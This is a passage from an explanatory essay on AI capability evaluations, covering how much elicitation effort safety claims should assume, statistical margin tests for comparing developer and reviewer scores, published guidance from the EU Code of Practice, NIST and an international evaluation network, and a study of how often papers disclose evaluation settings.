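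A curve also doesn't settle which level of effort the safety claim should cover. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one possible attacker in its security definitions as a group about as capable as ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million. Such a group could afford thousands of attempts at AISI's simulated network attacks, which cost AISI less than $200 per attempt. If a developer's claim covers attackers like these, the relevant part of the curve is far to the right of most published scores.

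### Lucky runs

The main objection to letting the higher score stand is that it rewards reviewers for luck. If the two set-ups are equally good, the reviewer will score higher about half the time by chance. A reviewer who tries five set-ups, each as good as the developer's, and reports the best result will beat the developer's single score five times out of six. Developers would then often have to explain gaps that are due only to chance.

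The rule can avoid most of this by accepting only a score from a fresh run of the winning set-up. The reviewer could still be lucky in the fresh run, so the developer should also be able to answer by passing the margin test, without finding a cause. In the 40-task example, a developer with equally good elicitation could usually pass with 13 runs per task on each side. The exception is a claim that the model can't do a particular task at all, because one legitimate success refutes it.

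This reply is less convincing for expensive tests. If the true success rate on a single long task like The Last Ones is 30%, an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin would take about 1,040 attempts per side. At AISI's limit of about $80 per attempt, that is roughly $83,000 per side. A 20-point margin would need only about 65 attempts per side, but could miss a much larger loss of ability. The precautionary rule seems reasonable where the threshold is close and repeats are cheap. Where repeats are expensive, the parties should agree on who pays for them before testing begins.

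### What published guidance asks for

Goemans and colleagues' template for a cyber safety case includes an explicit claim that the developer did not under-elicit the model. To support it, the developer documents the elicitation process and lets independent reviewers examine the report and the run transcripts. For the most demanding threat models, the testers keep improving prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning on development tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when no known method would predictably produce a large improvement.

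The template also notes that outsiders may know more than the testers. Some companies have reasons to keep their best techniques secret, and a government may have better fine-tuning data than the developer. A reviewer's higher score is direct evidence of this problem, but the template doesn't specify how large a gap would defeat the claim.

The EU Code is more demanding about statistics. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers who sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the abilities of likely attackers. The European Commission's text lists ways to show that an evaluation is sound, including large enough samples, measurements of statistical significance and power, and repeated tests under varied conditions. Measuring power makes it harder to use a non-significant result from a tiny test as evidence of safety. Developers must also keep a detailed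 description of their evaluations and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

Developers can comply with the underlying law in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's powers to enforce that law were due to begin in August 2026. A framework document from METR (2025), based partly on the Code, calls for "appropriate safety margins" and leaves the developer to choose their size.

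In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing and running benchmarks and on analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft separates run-to-run variance from task-sampling variance and encourages testers to release transcripts and results for individual tasks. The draft also notes that a high-stakes risk assessment may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour, which fits the precautionary policy better than an average does. The Princeton researchers want the draft to go further and require several runs per task.

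In February, NIST followed this with its report on benchmark and generalized accuracy. An interval meant for generalized accuracy is too wide for a comparison on the same tasks. Using it there favours the developer in an ordinary test but makes a margin test harder to pass. The report's preferred statistical models estimate each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. They often give narrower intervals for performance on new tasks, but they require more assumptions.

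The international network's guidance deals most directly with disagreements between scores. It advises outside evaluators to compare early results with the developer's and investigate substantial discrepancies, mainly to make sure they haven't tested a badly served copy of the model. This is sensible when the evaluator's score is lower, but an evaluator who treats the developer's score as correct may look for errors in their own higher score when it is right. The guidance doesn't define "substantial", and interpreting results is outside its scope.

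As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks to tune the set-up and only 20% to 30% for the final score. On a 40-task test, that leaves 8 to 12 tasks for the final score. With ten tasks and five runs each, even an observed gap of zero would have an upper bound of about 10 points, so the developer would fail a 5-point margin test. A reviewer planning a margin test should probably keep more tasks for the final score.

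### How often papers report their settings

All of this guidance depends on testers disclosing how they ran the model, and academic papers often don't. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts it examined gave the date of the evaluation. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether it was on. When a paper doesn't disclose this, readers can't tell whether a low score came from the model at full effort or with its reasoning switched off.

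An estimated 52.5% of abstracts described their findings as about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the median paper's model was also 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the 10.45-point figure relies partly on estimated test dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

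Several modest losses from weak settings can compound. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine choices that each preserve 90% of a model's performance would together leave 39%. They caution that the effects are not independent, since one good setting can partly make up for a bad one.

VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist for reporting the model version and how its capabilities were elicited. The audit behind it included no reruns of the evaluations, so it doesn't show how many of the published conclusions would change with better elicitation. Similarly, the checklist can reveal that a paper left out its token budget but not whether the budget was too small.
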